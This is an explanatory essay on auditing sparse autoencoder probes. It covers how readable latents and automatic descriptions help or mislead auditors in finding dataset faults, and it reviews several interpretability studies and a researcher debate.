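### Readers who trust the list

A person may predict a model's output correctly and still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features.

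Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, those who saw coefficients were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment, where a note pointed out that these apartments were unusual. The coefficients seem to have drawn attention away from the apartments, and the 162 concepts in the trial-completion probe of *SAE-Audit* could easily distract an auditor in the same way. But the participants were laypeople judging single predictions, so specialists looking for a flawed cue might do better.

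*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) comes closer to an audit by having participants judge models that relied on a wrong cue known to the researchers. Participants who had not been told about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanation methods tested. Among those who had been told, only the ones using TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to concepts the user chooses, rejected them. The study is not directly about sparse probes, but it suggests that researchers who know which fault to look for will overestimate how useful an explanation is to people who don't.

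*SAE-Audit* in effect tests a language model as the reader of a probe's coefficients. DeepSeek V4 Flash predicted the outcomes of clinical trials using a list of concepts from an L1 probe, which gave the direction and strength of each concept's association with the outcome. With the list, its average accuracy over the two classes rose by 10 to 12 points on all five tasks. When every direction was reversed, its accuracy fell below its unaided level on every task, by as much as 27.5 points. The study uses this to show that the content of the list matters, but it also means that the model did not detect that every direction was wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra was less affected. On the one task reported for it, its accuracy was 63.7% after it revised its answers with the reversed list, compared with 62.9% unaided.

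A blinded test of sparse probes would need some faulty ones. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations. It also describes how to train deliberately misaligned probes, which detect only features that accompany a concept. An experimenter could mix such probes with sound ones and see whether auditors can use the coefficients to identify the faulty ones.

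### Faults that SAE latents exposed

Kantamneni and colleagues acted as their own auditors, as did Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Neither group ran a blinded test, but both found real faults. The table also gives what a dense probe revealed about each:

| Fault | What the latent revealed | What a dense probe revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop | A latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation | The same fault: on over 2.5 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation |
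| CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, had many wrong labels | A latent for ungrammatical text fired on sentences labelled grammatical | The same fault: it confidently marked similar sentences as ungrammatical |
| The "living room" latent worked only in English | It was silent on the French phrase | Nothing, because the fault was in the latent |
| Only the harmless prompts in a safety dataset contained questions | A question-mark latent was among the best at separating the classes | Not tested |

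A dense probe also exposed both of the dataset faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found. Because a dense probe's coefficients are unreadable, they had to take the extra step of running it on other text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. The top token was the start-of-text marker and "Q" came third, so an auditor would still have had to notice the pattern among the rest. A dense probe also mixes all its cues into a single score, while a list of latents can show several cues separately.

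Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks from dense probes alone, but they thought that inspecting the highest-scoring text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, might have worked.

The CoLA latent had an AUC of 0.76 and fired on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. To check the labels, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with only 13%, so the models may have been wrong about some of the sentences.

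On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the majority far more often than the dense probe did. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. An auditor who relied on it would find more labelling errors but also raise more false alarms.

A dictionary also lets an auditor compare how the same latent performs on different tasks. One latent separated the classes in three news datasets with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was classifying by length rather than by topic, because it also had an AUC of 1.000 on a task about whether a text is short. Its automatic description mentions only mathematical and programming notation, so an auditor could not have learned this from the description alone.

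### Removing suspicious latents

If a list helps people find faults, removing the coordinates that look wrong should improve the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where SAE probes did poorly on altered test data. For each task, they took the eight latents whose averages differed most between classes. One language model described the latents, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task.

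Reducing the probe from eight latents to the top-ranked one raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. It seems to have lowered the AUC by 0.077 on a third task, identifying politicians. (The paper describes this change with the word "increases", but it concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which only makes sense if the AUC fell.) The gains were small compared with the damage from the altered data, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem.

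The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", the latent ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on French text (0.648, compared with 0.640 for the latent ranked first). The researchers suggest that the description may be poor or that the French test set may have a quirk.

Nothing in the top latent's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", suggested that it would fail in French. The researchers found the reason only after the probe had failed, by checking the latent on translations of the phrase into 15 languages. The latent helped them diagnose the failure, but an auditor with only the list would not have predicted it.

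### Naming a coordinate

Automatic descriptions are often wrong even when the latent is useful. The latent that fires on full stops has the description "statistical or numerical data and measurements". An auditor who trusted that description might conclude that machine-written texts contain more statistics.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, estimated how many of 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B had adequate descriptions. Three experts each judged about a hundred latents fully by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Descriptions were adequate for an estimated 45% to 51% of the latents. The most common failure was a latent with no coherent pattern, which a better description could not fix. The estimate is rough because the classifier often disagreed with more careful reference labels, which one of the researchers had made with help from a language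 model.

A procedure that relied only on automated scores correctly identified just 10% of these incoherent latents and passed 58% as well explained. Reading order also seemed to affect people's verdicts. The one expert who read the automatic descriptions before the example texts later changed three verdicts to "well explained", which the researchers attribute to anchoring.

The scores are also hard to interpret because a rule that never reads the description can score higher than language models on one common test. The test marks some tokens in a text and asks a language model whether they fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results for 500 latents in GPT-2 and found that the texts were usually cropped so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an average accuracy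 over the two classes of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks, and a more cautious assumption about them lowers the rule's score to 0.880. The language models did not appear to be using this shortcut.

*SAE-Audit* used a stricter check, keeping a latent only if a second language model, given just the name, could pick out the held-out passages where the latent was active. Of 11,082 named latents, 1,772 (16%) passed. The share of nameable coordinates was roughly half as large for neurons or a random dictionary. The lower share for neurons is probably due to polysemanticity, which *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) gives as the reason for the mixed results of early attempts to name neurons.

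The examples used for naming can mislead too. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a procedure in which a Lasso selects SAE features and a language model names each one by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all. This comparison leaves out weaker activation, which may have a different meaning. Wong and colleagues noticed that images from a single class share many patterns, only some of which activate the feature. They therefore showed workers examples from two classes and asked what the images had in common.

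The best protection is to treat a feature's name as a guess and test it. *Position* makes this argument for SAE features in general, because once a feature has a name, anyone can check whether the named concept predicts the target. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) goes further and tests whether a classifier depends on a suspected cue. A language model writes each cue as short code, such as a check for a certain word. Another model then edits texts to remove the cue without changing the correct answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction shifts.

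On a task about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, they confirmed 9 of 10 cues for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. They confirmed none for sentiment. A dataset can therefore contain a cue that a given classifier doesn't rely on. An auditor could test a sparse probe the same way, for example by removing the final full stop from each text and checking whether the score changes.

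### Is a probe interpretability if nobody reads it?

Commenters on the post by Smith and colleagues discussed whether it makes sense to compare SAEs with dense probes as interpretability methods. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that if researchers use a probe only as a classifier and never examine its direction, "you should count probing as a non-interp baseline". If such a baseline beats SAEs, the result counts against the need for interpretability in general, not just against SAEs. But he thought that using a dense probe to find a fault in a dataset arguably was interpretability, so a dense probe's success there would favor one interpretability method over another.

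He also doubted that sparse probing is a fair test of SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because there is no strong reason to expect that using few concepts helps a classifier generalise. He thought it would be fairer to let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, put more weight on the practical outcome. If SAEs are supposed to be useful, he argued, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. On this view, it hardly matters what we call the dense probe. It worked and the SAE probes were clearly worse, which suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He added that this experiment was only one of several reasons his team lost confidence in SAEs.

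Marks seems right that a probe nobody reads is only a baseline, but Nanda's point still applies to anyone choosing a detector. The pruning experiment is close to the test Marks called fair, although a language model did the judging instead of a person, and the pruning helped only a little.

Marks saw the most value when researchers know about a wrong cue but have no data that separates it from the right one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated test of whether SAEs can remove such a cue. The test trains a classifier on biased data, sets the latents most associated with the known cue to zero, and measures accuracy on balanced data. Success would show that the latents help remove a fault, but not that they help anyone discover it. Marks also acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words worked well too on one well-known task of this kind, predicting people's professions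 from their biographies.

### Two accurate probes with different accounts

Even a correct reading of a probe can give an incomplete picture of its task. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the harmless ones include many questions, as in the dataset that Smith and colleagues had to clean. Two latents, with invented numbers, are either active or silent on each prompt:

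| | Question marks | Dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|
| Active on harmful prompts | 0 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Active on harmless prompts | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Accuracy of a probe on this latent alone | 90% | 90% |

The class averages differ by 0.8 for both latents. If the researcher doesn't standardise the latents and uses a penalty strong enough to keep only one, small differences between samples will determine which one the L1 probe selects.

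An auditor who sees that the only selected latent is labeled "question marks" will spot the fault immediately. If half the prompts in each class of a new dataset are questions, this probe's accuracy falls to 50%. An auditor who sees only "dangerous topics" may reasonably approve the probe, which could stay at 90% on the new prompts. But this auditor would not learn that the training data contains a shortcut, and might approve a dense probe that relies on the shortcut after training on the same data. In either case, removing the selected latent and refitting the probe would reveal the other cue.

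Two models can also agree on every test case but have different coefficients. In the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave identical rounded predictions for every apartment the participants saw. The smaller model uses only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while the larger one also uses features such as the distance to a school. An auditor checking whether that distance affects the predicted price would reach a different conclusion from each model's coefficients, but could not tell from the predictions in the study which model had produced them.
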